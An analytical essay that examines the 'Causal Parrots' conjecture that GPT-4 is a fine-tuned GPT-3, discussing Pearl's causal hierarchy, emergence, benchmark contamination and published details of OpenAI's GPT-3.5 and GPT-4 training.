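# Is GPT-4 a fine-tuned GPT-3? What the conjecture means for claims of emergent causal ability

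## The conjecture and the concepts it uses

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers disagree about whether such models can reason about cause and effect or only repeat what people have written about it. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that the models only repeat it. They put simple causal questions to several models, and GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3 on some of them. They suggested as one possible explanation that GPT-4 might count as GPT-3 with extra training on data that included their own test questions.

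### The two passages

The idea first appears in the results. GPT-4 correctly answered about 92% of the questions on everyday physics and all of those on chains of causes, while GPT-3 correctly answered 61% and 45%. The authors then pointed out that GPT-4 was the only model in their comparison trained after many of the questions were public. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop version of the same work, had put them online. The authors had also sent their questions to OpenAI's models through its API, under terms that let OpenAI reuse them. They could not prove that the questions had entered GPT-4's training data in either way. Still, they wrote that "we could consider GPT-4 as a fine-tuned version of GPT-3", with their data as part of the training data, and immediately called this "a purely speculative comment".

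The second passage is in the discussion of related work. Zhijing Jin and others had released a benchmark of causal questions, later known as Corr2Cause. Released models did poorly on it, and did better after further training on the task. Zečević and colleagues found this consistent with "our conjecture on GPT-4 being a 'fine-tuned GPT-3,'" at least for the causal experiments in their paper.

In the results section, "conjecture" refers to the claim that GPT-4 had seen the questions. In the related work section, it refers to the claim that GPT-4 is a "fine-tuned GPT-3", and the label "speculative" is missing. Anyone who cites the conjecture should say which claim they mean and should probably restore the label.

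### Training and prompting

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, and it produces a base model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) pretrained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" on its own usually means the largest.

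Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Brown and colleagues wrote that the dataset for a single task usually has thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They credited fine-tuning with strong benchmark results, but warned that a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset may do badly on data unlike it, so its benchmark score may exaggerate how well it performs the underlying task. That warning is probably why "it is only fine-tuned" sounds like a criticism.

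Testers often use a model off the shelf, meaning as its developer released it, but the developer may well have fine-tuned it already. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its further training. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the make-up of the data and the details of the method. GPT-4 is certainly fine-tuned, but people dispute which model OpenAI started from and whether the data included causal questions like those in *Causal Parrots*.

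Prompting changes what a model does without changing its weights. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the question; Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, only an instruction. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning to each example. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a problem about tennis balls. Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many does he have now? An ordinary example gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought example first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then gets a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary example, it answers 27, which is wrong. After the chain-of-thought example,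 it writes out the steps and gets the correct answer, 9.

Prompting matters for the conjecture because GPT-3 also answered all 20 questions about causal chains correctly when Zečević and colleagues gave it four worked examples with reasoning. It matched GPT-4 on that test without any new training. However, Zečević and colleagues cautioned that once a prompt contains a pattern of reasoning, nobody can tell whether the model understands the task or copies the pattern.

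### Pearl's causal hierarchy

The theory behind *Causal Parrots* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. His short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives everyday examples.

- Association is about what one observes. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can read this off its sales records. In symbols it is P(y | x), the probability of y given that one sees x.
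- Intervention is about what would happen if someone acted. What happens to sales if the shop doubles the price? Old records alone cannot settle this, since customers may behave differently under the new price. The notation is P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks that someone sets x rather than merely observing it.
- Counterfactuals are about what would have happened otherwise. Someone took an aspirin and the headache went away; was it the aspirin? Here one writes P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′): the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome y′.

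A model that can answer questions at one level can answer those below it, but not necessarily those above it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels. It is therefore puzzling that a language model, which learns passively from text, can answer questions about interventions correctly. Zečević and colleagues argued that the text itself states causal facts, and that language models reproduce those statements. They formalize text of this kind with a "meta SCM", a causal model whose observed data describe another causal model. They also argued that fine-tuning supplies causal statements suited to the task without changing the model's design. Their remark about GPT-4 builds on this view.

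However, the questions on which GPT-4 improved most sharply state the causal facts and require the model only to combine them. A typical question is "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" These questions don't test whether a model can move up Pearl's levels. A perfect score shows that a model can link stated premises, at least in that format, but not whether it could work out from observations that A causes B.

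### Emergent abilities

The rival description of GPT-4's improvement is that a new ability emerged. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and most later work uses this definition. The paper identifies such abilities by plotting performance against model scale. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. In the paper's survey, GPT-3 models score close to zero on short arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then their scores rise sharply at 13 billion parameters.

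A curve like that plots several models from one family, built in much the same way, so they differ mainly in size. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-4 has only two points, too few to tell a sudden jump from a steady slope. OpenAI also never disclosed GPT-4's size, so the second point's position on the horizontal axis is unknown.

Other differences between two released models can also produce the gap. Wei and colleagues describe 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, performed near chance, while a version of Google's PaLM with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute did better than chance. Better data or a different architecture might explain PaLM's advantage, but nobody had separated their effects because retraining models of that size would have been too expensive. If someone had compared only the small PaLM with a weaker model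 of the same size, the difference would have looked like a new ability, even though scale had nothing to do with it.

More recent work treats this as a continuing problem. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of openly trained reference models, includes a warning that a steep line between two outside models may partly reflect a weak smaller model. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, started from a panel of released models that differed at once in scale, data, architecture and later training. To separate the effects of scale and later training, the researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters, each both as a base model and after its later training. On series of numbers that end in a crash, greater size and later training each made long-range forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse than either alone. The comparison matters here because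 it allowed an estimate of each contribution, which the two scores in *Causal Parrots* do not.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 objection by Schaeffer and others that many sudden jumps in scores come from all-or-nothing marking, and that the same models improve smoothly on finer measures. Wei and colleagues had already seen some of this on six tasks, where the models assigned more probability to the right answer well before they began to give it. They did not think marking explained every jump, since jumps also appear on classification tasks, where partial credit doesn't apply. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability that grows smoothly under a finer measure should still count as emergent. The causal questions in *Causal Parrots* were all-or-nothing, so the large difference in scores could hide a gradual improvement.

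None of this favors the conjecture. It means only that the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is poor evidence of emergence, whatever caused it.

### Three readings of the conjecture

Taken literally, "GPT-4 is a fine-tuned GPT-3" means that OpenAI took GPT-3's trained weights and continued training them until they became GPT-4. The two models should then have the same architecture. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so GPT-4 should also have 96 unless OpenAI enlarged the network along the way. A record showing that OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 from fresh weights would refute the literal reading. Zečević and colleagues offer no argument for the literal reading. They write "could consider" and later put "fine-tuned GPT-3" in quotation marks, which suggests that they meant a comparison.

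The exposure reading is that GPT-4 had seen the test questions. This is usually called contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, and it requires neither a link between GPT-4 and GPT-3 nor fine-tuning. The two question sets flagged as possibly contaminated hold 56 questions in total, far fewer than the thousands of examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set, and they could have entered the training data during pretraining. If exposure explains the gain, GPT-4 should score lower on newly written questions of the same form and difficulty than on the published ones.

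Exposure to the test questions may also explain little about GPT-4's answers, even if it happened. The appendix that Willig and colleagues put online in June 2022 prints the physics questions beside the answers of three older models, and those answers are often wrong. Asked what happens to a block on three supports when the right one is removed, GPT-3 replied that the block would fall to the left. A model that had memorized the page would have memorized this mistake along with the question. The dates also make exposure less likely, since OpenAI says the vast majority of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, nine months before the appendix appeared, though it mentions a small amount of later material.

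On the functional reading, the conjecture is that GPT-4's gain on causal questions is the kind GPT-3 would have got from fine-tuning on such questions, however OpenAI made GPT-4. This reading seems closest to what the authors meant, given how they view fine-tuning and that they limited the remark to their own experiments. If it is right, the performance of GPT-4 and of a GPT-3 fine-tuned on causal questions should drop in much the same way on an out-of-distribution test, one whose items differ in form from the training data. If only the fine-tuned GPT-3's performance dropped, that would count against the functional reading.

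The benchmark result that the authors cite gives the conjecture little support. It shows that fine-tuning raised the scores of other models on another test, which we would expect whether GPT-4's own gain came from task-like data, greater size or better pretraining.

### The further inference about new capacities

None of the three readings implies that GPT-4 has no new capacity, although calling it a fine-tuned GPT-3 invites that inference. A model that starts from GPT-3's weights can, with enough further training, learn to do things that GPT-3 could not. If a model has already seen the 56 questions in a test, its score is not good evidence of whether it could solve a new one. On the functional reading, the gain resembles the effect of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning might teach a narrow pattern or a general procedure, and we cannot tell from the resemblance which one the model learned.

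As Wei and colleagues use the term, an ability can be emergent even if it comes from fine-tuning. Their list of emergent abilities includes instruction following, which developers produce by fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. In the experiments they cite, this fine-tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only at around 100 billion.

The conclusion "no new capacity" requires an extra premise about what fine-tuning does. Zečević and colleagues could use their conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only by reproducing correlated statements from their training text. But they apply that conjecture to pretraining as much as to fine-tuning. If it is true, GPT-4 would be a causal parrot even if OpenAI had built it from scratch and never trained it on their questions, so whether it is a fine-tuned GPT-3 would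 make no difference.

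## The theoretical argument that causal answers are repeated from text

Zečević and colleagues wanted to explain why language models often answer questions about interventions correctly, even though a theorem about Pearl's hierarchy seems to rule this out.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The theorem concerns structural causal models, or SCMs. Bareinboim and colleagues define an SCM as having four parts: background variables, whose causes lie outside the model; observed variables; a function for each observed variable, which computes its value from some of the other variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. One represents an intervention by replacing a variable's function with a fixed value and leaving the other functions alone. Anyone who has the complete SCM can calculate what people would observe, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened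 if a variable had taken a different value.

These calculations can give very different results. In one of their examples, doctors mostly give a drug to patients with a certain symptom, and only patients with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom. About 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if the doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug looks helpful in the records because it goes mainly to people who were likely to survive anyway.

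Another of their examples shows that even a clever analyst could not work out the second pair of numbers from the records alone. It has two models, and in both, two fair coins are tossed for each patient. In the first model, one coin decides whether the patient gets a treatment and the other decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second model, patients get the treatment when their coins match, and they recover if the first coin lands heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose coins land tails and then heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. Both models produce the same records, with a quarter of the patients in each combination of treatment and recovery. Yet if everyone were treated, half would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second, and an analyst could not tell which model is correct by collecting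 more records of the same kind.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that every SCM has a rival like this, which matches it on all observations but differs on some intervention. The full theorem also covers counterfactuals. For an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that a lower level fully determines a higher one is zero.

However, the theorem applies to someone who has data but no causal assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, because much of the work in their field is about which causal conclusions follow from observations and modest assumptions, such as a graph of which variables affect which. Zečević and colleagues are less careful in their closing discussion, where they write that the theorem prohibits any causal inference from purely observational data for any model.

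The missing assumptions can amount to a lot of information. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of SCMs whose answers about observations can be described in constant length, while describing their answers about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables. Unlimited observational data do not close the gap. For language models, the paper concludes only that training on observational prediction need not produce competence with interventions in the worst case.

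### How text can supply the missing assumptions

Zečević and colleagues see a "loop hole" in the theorem because the data might contain the causal assumptions. A scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many places and try to infer which affects the other, but someone with an encyclopedia can just read that it gets colder as one goes higher. Language models train on a lot of such text. One dataset used for Meta's model OPT includes more than 6 GiB from Wikipedia. Some of what people write is false, which would explain why the models are sometimes wrong.

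In an episode of Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast with the causality researchers Emre Kıcıman and Amit Sharma, one of them recalled expecting ChatGPT to fail at causal questions because it had learned only from observations. But it correctly answered that smoking causes lung cancer and that lung cancer does not cause smoking. Many texts discuss this link, so ChatGPT could easily have repeated the answers from its training data.

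Zečević and colleagues make the idea precise by defining a meta SCM. An SCM M2 is meta with respect to another SCM, M1, if one can answer questions about interventions in M1 from the observational distribution of M2. For example, M1 might be a model of the weather, and M2 a model of how people come to write encyclopedia articles about the weather.

Their worked example starts from a real correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate per person tend to have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, X = 1 means that a country eats a lot of chocolate and Y = 1 means that it has many laureates. Three independent fair coins, E1, E2 and E3, each come up 0 or 1, and E3 stands for wealth:

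X = E3 and E1  
Y = E3 and E2

X is 1 only when E3 and E1 are both 1, so P(X = 1) = 1/4. In the same way, P(Y = 1) = 1/4. Both are 1 only when all three coins are 1, which has probability 1/8. Therefore

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = (1/8) / (1/4) = 1/2.

Half of the chocolate-loving countries have many laureates, twice the overall rate. Now suppose that someone makes every country eat a lot of chocolate. This replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the equation for Y alone, so

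P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(E3 = 1 and E2 = 1) = 1/4.

We can't tell from the observed frequencies that 1/4 is the right answer. They fit equally well with a model in which chocolate helps, and a country has many laureates with probability 1/2 if it eats a lot of chocolate and 1/6 if it doesn't. In that model, the answer to the question about the intervention is 1/2.

A sentence of text can be enough to answer the causal question. The meta SCM in the example has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph X ← Z → Y, where Z is wealth. The graph has no arrow from chocolate (X) to laureates (Y), so forcing people to eat chocolate doesn't change the number of laureates, and the answer is P(Y = 1) = 1/4.

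But the graph does not contain the number 1/4. To get it, one has to take the graph from the text and the frequency of laureates from the statistics, then do a little causal reasoning by applying the rule that changing X cannot change Y when no causal path leads from X to Y. A model that could only repeat sentences would fail unless it had read one that stated the answer. So the example shows that text can hold the information needed for a causal answer, but it doesn't support the claim that language models get their answers by repetition.

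### The conjecture about correlated causal facts

That further claim is the correlation of causal facts (CCF) conjecture. Let Q be questions about interventions in M1, let A be their correct answers as they appear in the observational data of M2, and let f be the language model. The conjecture is:

f(Q) = A ⟺ f(Q) minimizes training error.

Zečević and colleagues argue that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the relevant fact was in its training data and that fact's correlation with the question makes it the best answer under the training objective.

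They list three things that a proof would require:

1. identifying the meta SCM that generated the causal facts in the training data;
2. showing that those facts are the answers with the lowest training loss;
3. showing that language models do give those facts as answers.

They call the first two "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate", and their experiments address only the third. But a model that reached the correct answers by reasoning would also pass the third test. They add that the models' correct answers drew on facts one would expect to find in training text, which they count as favorable evidence rather than proof. This evidence is weak, because a model that reasons would also do best on the subjects it has read most about.

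The formula and the verbal version are also different claims. The formula covers only training error, which a network can lower either by memorizing answers or by learning a procedure that generates them. It doesn't predict how the model should answer a question that never appeared in training, because there is no training error on that question to minimize. Yet new questions are where we would expect a parrot and a reasoner to differ. The formula also fails where most writers are wrong, because the popular mistake then has the lowest training error.

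The verbal version is bolder and easier to test. One correct answer that was neither in the training text nor a lucky guess would refute it, so tests with invented words are useful. A defender could reply that the "fact" in the training data may be a general rule, such as that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. But "parrot" is a poor name for a model that has learned this rule and applies it to new cases, because doing so is a simple kind of causal reasoning.

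The paper's headline claim that language models "cannot be causal" has a similar problem. Zečević and colleagues write elsewhere that a model is causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from. By that definition, a language model that correctly answers a question about the effects of smoking is causal with respect to that question. The headline claim seems to rest on a stricter standard, that understanding, as opposed to knowing, comes from learning on physical measurements. Most people would fail that standard on most subjects, and Zečević and colleagues themselves remark that people usually recall that higher places are colder without consulting measurements.

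### Text as a record of experiments

The theorem compares observations of a system with interventions on the same system. A collection of text is observational data about writing, because nobody intervened on the writers. But the text can still describe interventions in medicine or physics, as a report of a drug trial does.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) dispute a claim from the workshop version of *Causal Parrots*, that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess". Zečević and colleagues repeat the claim in the later paper. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue that a passive learner can acquire a general strategy for finding causes, which is to experiment on a new system first and then use the results. The learner must be able to intervene on the new system, but it doesn't need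 to have intervened during training.

They tested this with a network that learned by imitating an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected in a new way. The expert intervened on each variable in turn and then chose the best action for raising a target variable. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then gave the network new systems in which the strongest influences on E came through D. The network experimented, found the link and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's strategy better than they matched two simple heuristics or two strategies based on correlations.

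The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, on a text game. One feature of the objects (color, shape or texture) secretly determined the reward, and Chinchilla could change objects to find out which. The prompt had four worked examples, and the secret feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could still succeed when the secret feature was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

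These results count against the idea that a model trained on passive data can only repeat the causal facts in that data. They do not contradict the theorem, because both learners got their information about the new system by experimenting on it. The evidence is narrower for language models than for the imitation learner, since the researchers selected the examples in the prompt for good performance, and the game is far simpler than most real causal problems. Lampinen and colleagues also stress that active learning can work much better than passive learning. And a model that can experiment may still do badly on the task in *Causal Parrots*, where it has to answer a written question without experimenting.

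### Answers that were never in the training data

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, later tested the verbal version of the conjecture more directly, though in a small artificial world. They built all 59,049 SCMs of a simple type, with four variables and connections of strength −1, 0 or 1, and wrote two kinds of strings about them in a made-up language. Data strings recorded noisy results, often after an intervention. Inference strings contained a counterfactual question and its correct answer. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, to predict the next token of these strings. For 1,000 of the SCMs, they included only data strings in the training set.

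The network then answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 SCMs almost perfectly. Its average error in predicting a variable's mean was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always predicted the overall average. Its error was about the same, 0.017, on SCMs for which it had seen both kinds of strings. It must have combined what it learned about each SCM from the data strings with a method of inference learned from other SCMs.

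The researchers also looked for the SCMs inside the network. Each SCM is defined by ten numbers. The researchers could read one of these from the network's internal activity with almost perfect accuracy, but their accuracy on the hardest was only about 50%, where guessing would give 33%. In one example, they altered the activity to encode a connection that the real SCM lacked, and the network's answers changed to those that would be correct if the connection existed.

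The verbal version of the conjecture is false for this network, because the correct answers were not in its training data. Zečević and colleagues could fairly object that the training strings were accurate, uniform and full of interventions, unlike text from the internet, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte call their own setting a toy. The experiment shows that next-token prediction can produce causal inference, but it does not show whether it did so in GPT-4.

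Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, interpret attention, the mechanism by which a GPT model weighs earlier tokens, as encoding a separate causal model for each sequence. They gave sequences of random legal moves to networks trained on real games of Othello and chess. The networks were more likely to continue with a legal move when the attention encoded a causal structure with high confidence. Rohekar and colleagues concede that attention captures only associations, the lowest level of the causal hierarchy, and that inferring causes from them requires further assumptions.

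Two other papers also rely on structure in the sequence. Math and Lienhart argue in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph* that next-token predictors implicitly learn which events in their data are independent of one another given the rest. They use what the predictors learn to find causes in records such as vehicle diagnostics. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of a token sequence if the tokens are ordered in time and standard causal assumptions hold.

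This work is less relevant to the conjecture than the papers' titles suggest. In a game or an event log, each token is an event, so causal structure among the tokens is causal structure in the system. Ordinary prose only describes events, and the order of its words can differ from the order of what happened. The sentence "The headache went away because she took an aspirin" mentions the effect before the cause. Even if we knew exactly how each word depends on earlier words, we could not learn from that alone what aspirin does.

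### Pearl's revised view

Pearl once thought that the hierarchy set a firm limit on this kind of machine learning. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argued that purely observational information cannot answer interventional questions, and that the choice of training objective makes no difference if the system only optimizes some property of the observed data.

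Pearl changed his mind about part of this after trying ChatGPT. In an interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he told Mackenzie (2023) that he had to reconsider his proof because he had overlooked that training text might contain causal information. He now thought the restrictions no longer held for language models, since text may include information from the second and third levels.

His example was a puzzle about a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot on the captain's signal and either shot would kill the prisoner. The puzzle asks whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first warned that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it correctly answered that the second soldier's shot would still have killed him. The puzzle comes from *The Book of Why*, which Pearl and Mackenzie published in 2018, so the solution may have been in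 ChatGPT's training data.

Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He predicted that it would have to be prompted again from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure. His position is close to that of Zečević and colleagues, but it makes the disagreement empirical. Since Pearl accepts that text can contain the necessary information, we can't use the theorem to determine whether a model will generalize from one problem to another, and he reported no test of that in the interview. The network that Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained transferred a method of inference from some systems to others, so next-token training doesn't in principle prevent such generalization.

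Pearl seems to have remained skeptical. In a later conversation, according to the blog post *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors", though he thought they might eventually help with causal inference, especially in combination with causal models. In January 2026 he and Harris discussed why language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026). The philosophers Wu and Yu argue in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that models such as GPT-4 have refuted his criticism of AI, but that SCMs are still valuable as a theory and as a way to equip machines for causal inference.

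### The extension to fine-tuning

Zečević and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning a model for a task just means finding the right meta SCM for that task, meaning one that correctly describes how the task's subject works. They guessed that it does. They reasoned that the model's design stays the same, so the conjecture should still apply, with the correlations between questions and causal facts now in the fine-tuning data.

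Even if GPT-4 has the same design as GPT-3, it may not answer causal questions in the same way. Within the limits set by its design, a network's weights determine what it computes, and fine-tuning changes those weights. In Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment, a network trained on worked inferences about some SCMs learned a method that it then applied to others. They trained the network from scratch, so this is not direct evidence about fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on causal questions might likewise teach a model a method in addition to facts.

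Fine-tuning also doesn't always mean supplying more statements. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4 by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning puts a machine at "level one and three-fourths", because it learns from interventions but can't infer the effects of actions it hasn't tried or of new combinations. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with active fine-tuning to develop more robust causal strategies than models with passive training alone. Ratings of chat answers probably teach a model more about what people like to read than about physics or medicine, so the benefit for causal questions may be small. Still, "training error", meaning error in predicting the next token, doesn't describe this stage well, and the conjecture would have to be reformulated to cover it.

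Even if the conjecture is true, it can't explain why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3, because the formula doesn't include the stage of training at which the model learned a fact. That would require evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-4, or experiments that change one stage of training at a time.

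## What is documented about GPT-4's training

OpenAI has never fully explained how it made GPT-4, but it describes the model as having its own base model and training run, which makes the literal reading of the conjecture very unlikely. The exposure reading is harder to dismiss, because the questions from *Causal Parrots* could have reached GPT-4 in several ways before its release, although the dates are evidence against most of them.

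### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 and offered them under other names. According to OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022), InstructGPT is GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback to follow instructions. It came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Rickard's *GPT Lineage* describes Codex, the model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, as a GPT-3 model that OpenAI fine-tuned on code from GitHub.

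GPT-3.5 is a family of later models. OpenAI traced the family to a base model called code-davinci-002 in its model index for researchers, which is no longer online.

| Model | What OpenAI built it from | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (the largest GPT-3) | No earlier model | Pretraining on text |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Fine-tuning on answers that people wrote |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Fine-tuning on answers that people wrote and on model answers to which people gave top marks |
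| Codex | A GPT-3 model | Training on code from GitHub |
| code-davinci-002 | Unclear | Training on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | The same kind of fine-tuning as for text-davinci-001 |
| text-davinci-003 | "An improvement on" text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning from people's comparisons of answers |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | "An improvement on" text-davinci-003 | Optimization for chat |

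The origin of code-davinci-002 is the least certain part of this history. Rickard describes it as a combination of Codex with the instruction tuning from InstructGPT. OpenAI called it a base model and said that text-davinci-002 was an InstructGPT model built on it, so the instruction tuning must have come afterwards. OpenAI is the better authority on its own models, but we can't tell from the term "base model" whether training began from random weights or from those of GPT-3 or Codex.

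An "improvement on" an older model does not have to start from that model's weights. OpenAI's public software for splitting text into tokens, tiktoken, uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, but about 100,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. A network's first and last layers need weights for every token in its vocabulary, so OpenAI could not have produced gpt-3.5-turbo just by training text-davinci-003 for longer.

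This history also affects the comparison in *Causal Parrots*, since "GPT-3" can mean the base model or one of its fine-tuned versions. Zečević and colleagues identify theirs as text-similarity-davinci-001. OpenAI used names of that form for models that turn a text into a list of numbers, which lets users measure how similar two texts are. Those models were not meant for writing answers, so the answers probably came from a related model, perhaps text-davinci-001. If they came from text-davinci-001, OpenAI had fine-tuned both models in the comparison, and the gap between them could still come from the amount or kind of fine-tuning, but not from GPT-4 being the only one fine-tuned.

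### GPT-4's own training run

OpenAI wrote in its March 2023 launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that it had spent two years rebuilding its entire system for training models and had designed a supercomputer for the purpose with Microsoft's Azure. About a year before the launch, it trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the new system. It then fixed some bugs and carried out what it called "our GPT-4 training run", which produced the GPT-4 base model. GPT-3 dates from 2020, before the rebuilding began, and OpenAI does not mention it as a starting point.

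OpenAI also reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. It trained a series of much smaller models by the same method, the largest with one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, or compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it then fitted this curve to their losses:

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

Here C is the compute used in training and L is the final loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from the run. OpenAI tested the prediction on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and the prediction was accurate.

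This is indirect evidence that GPT-4 did not start from GPT-3's weights. The small models presumably started from random weights, and a GPT-4 that started with what GPT-3 had learned might have finished below their curve. But the head start might have been too small to notice. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis estimated in July 2023 that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3.

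SemiAnalysis also estimated that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion in 96. OpenAI has not confirmed the GPT-4 figures, and in its technical report it gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding such details.

The vocabulary is better evidence, because anyone can inspect it. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, which is larger than GPT-3's. To turn GPT-3 into GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to replace the layers that read and write tokens, and probably enlarge the rest of the network. Developers can do both, so we can't rule out that some of GPT-3's weights went into GPT-4. But nothing OpenAI has published suggests this, and "fine-tuned" would be a misleading word for a model changed that much.

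The same series of small models could have helped with the question of emergence. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI accurately predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It found other abilities harder to predict. In one test, hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision when the outcome may suggest the wrong answer. Earlier models had done worse on this test as their compute increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI had a series of models, differing mainly in scale, that it could have used to plot performance on causal questions against compute, but it published no such plot.

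### GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of the exams it used to evaluate GPT-4 to both the base model and the model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to an appendix to the technical report, the base model averaged 73.7% and the fine-tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's capabilities seem to come primarily from pretraining. It added that human feedback worsens exam performance unless the developers work to prevent this. Similarly, Rickard notes that InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse overall on academic benchmarks, a decline that OpenAI's researchers called an "alignment tax".

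These averages make it less likely that the final stage of training taught GPT-4 to solve test problems in general. They don't show how that stage affected its answers to causal questions, which OpenAI did not test separately. Gains on some exams could also have offset losses on others. And the functional reading is about fine-tuning on thousands of examples of a single task, which differs from training on human feedback.

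Fine-tuning made a large difference on some tests. TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids false statements that sound plausible, such as popular misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was far ahead after OpenAI gave it the same kind of human-feedback training that GPT-3.5 had received. Someone comparing only the released models might have credited the whole gap to better pretraining. The base model's confidence in an answer also generally matched its chance of being right, and fine-tuning made that match poorer.

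The TruthfulQA result may be relevant to some of the physics questions in *Causal Parrots*. One group varies the trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, and *Causal Parrots* reports that every model except GPT-4 chose the metal. Resisting a tempting wrong answer is close to what TruthfulQA tests, so human feedback could explain part of GPT-4's advantage on these questions. This explanation fits the questions about chains of causes less well, because they involve no popular misconception.

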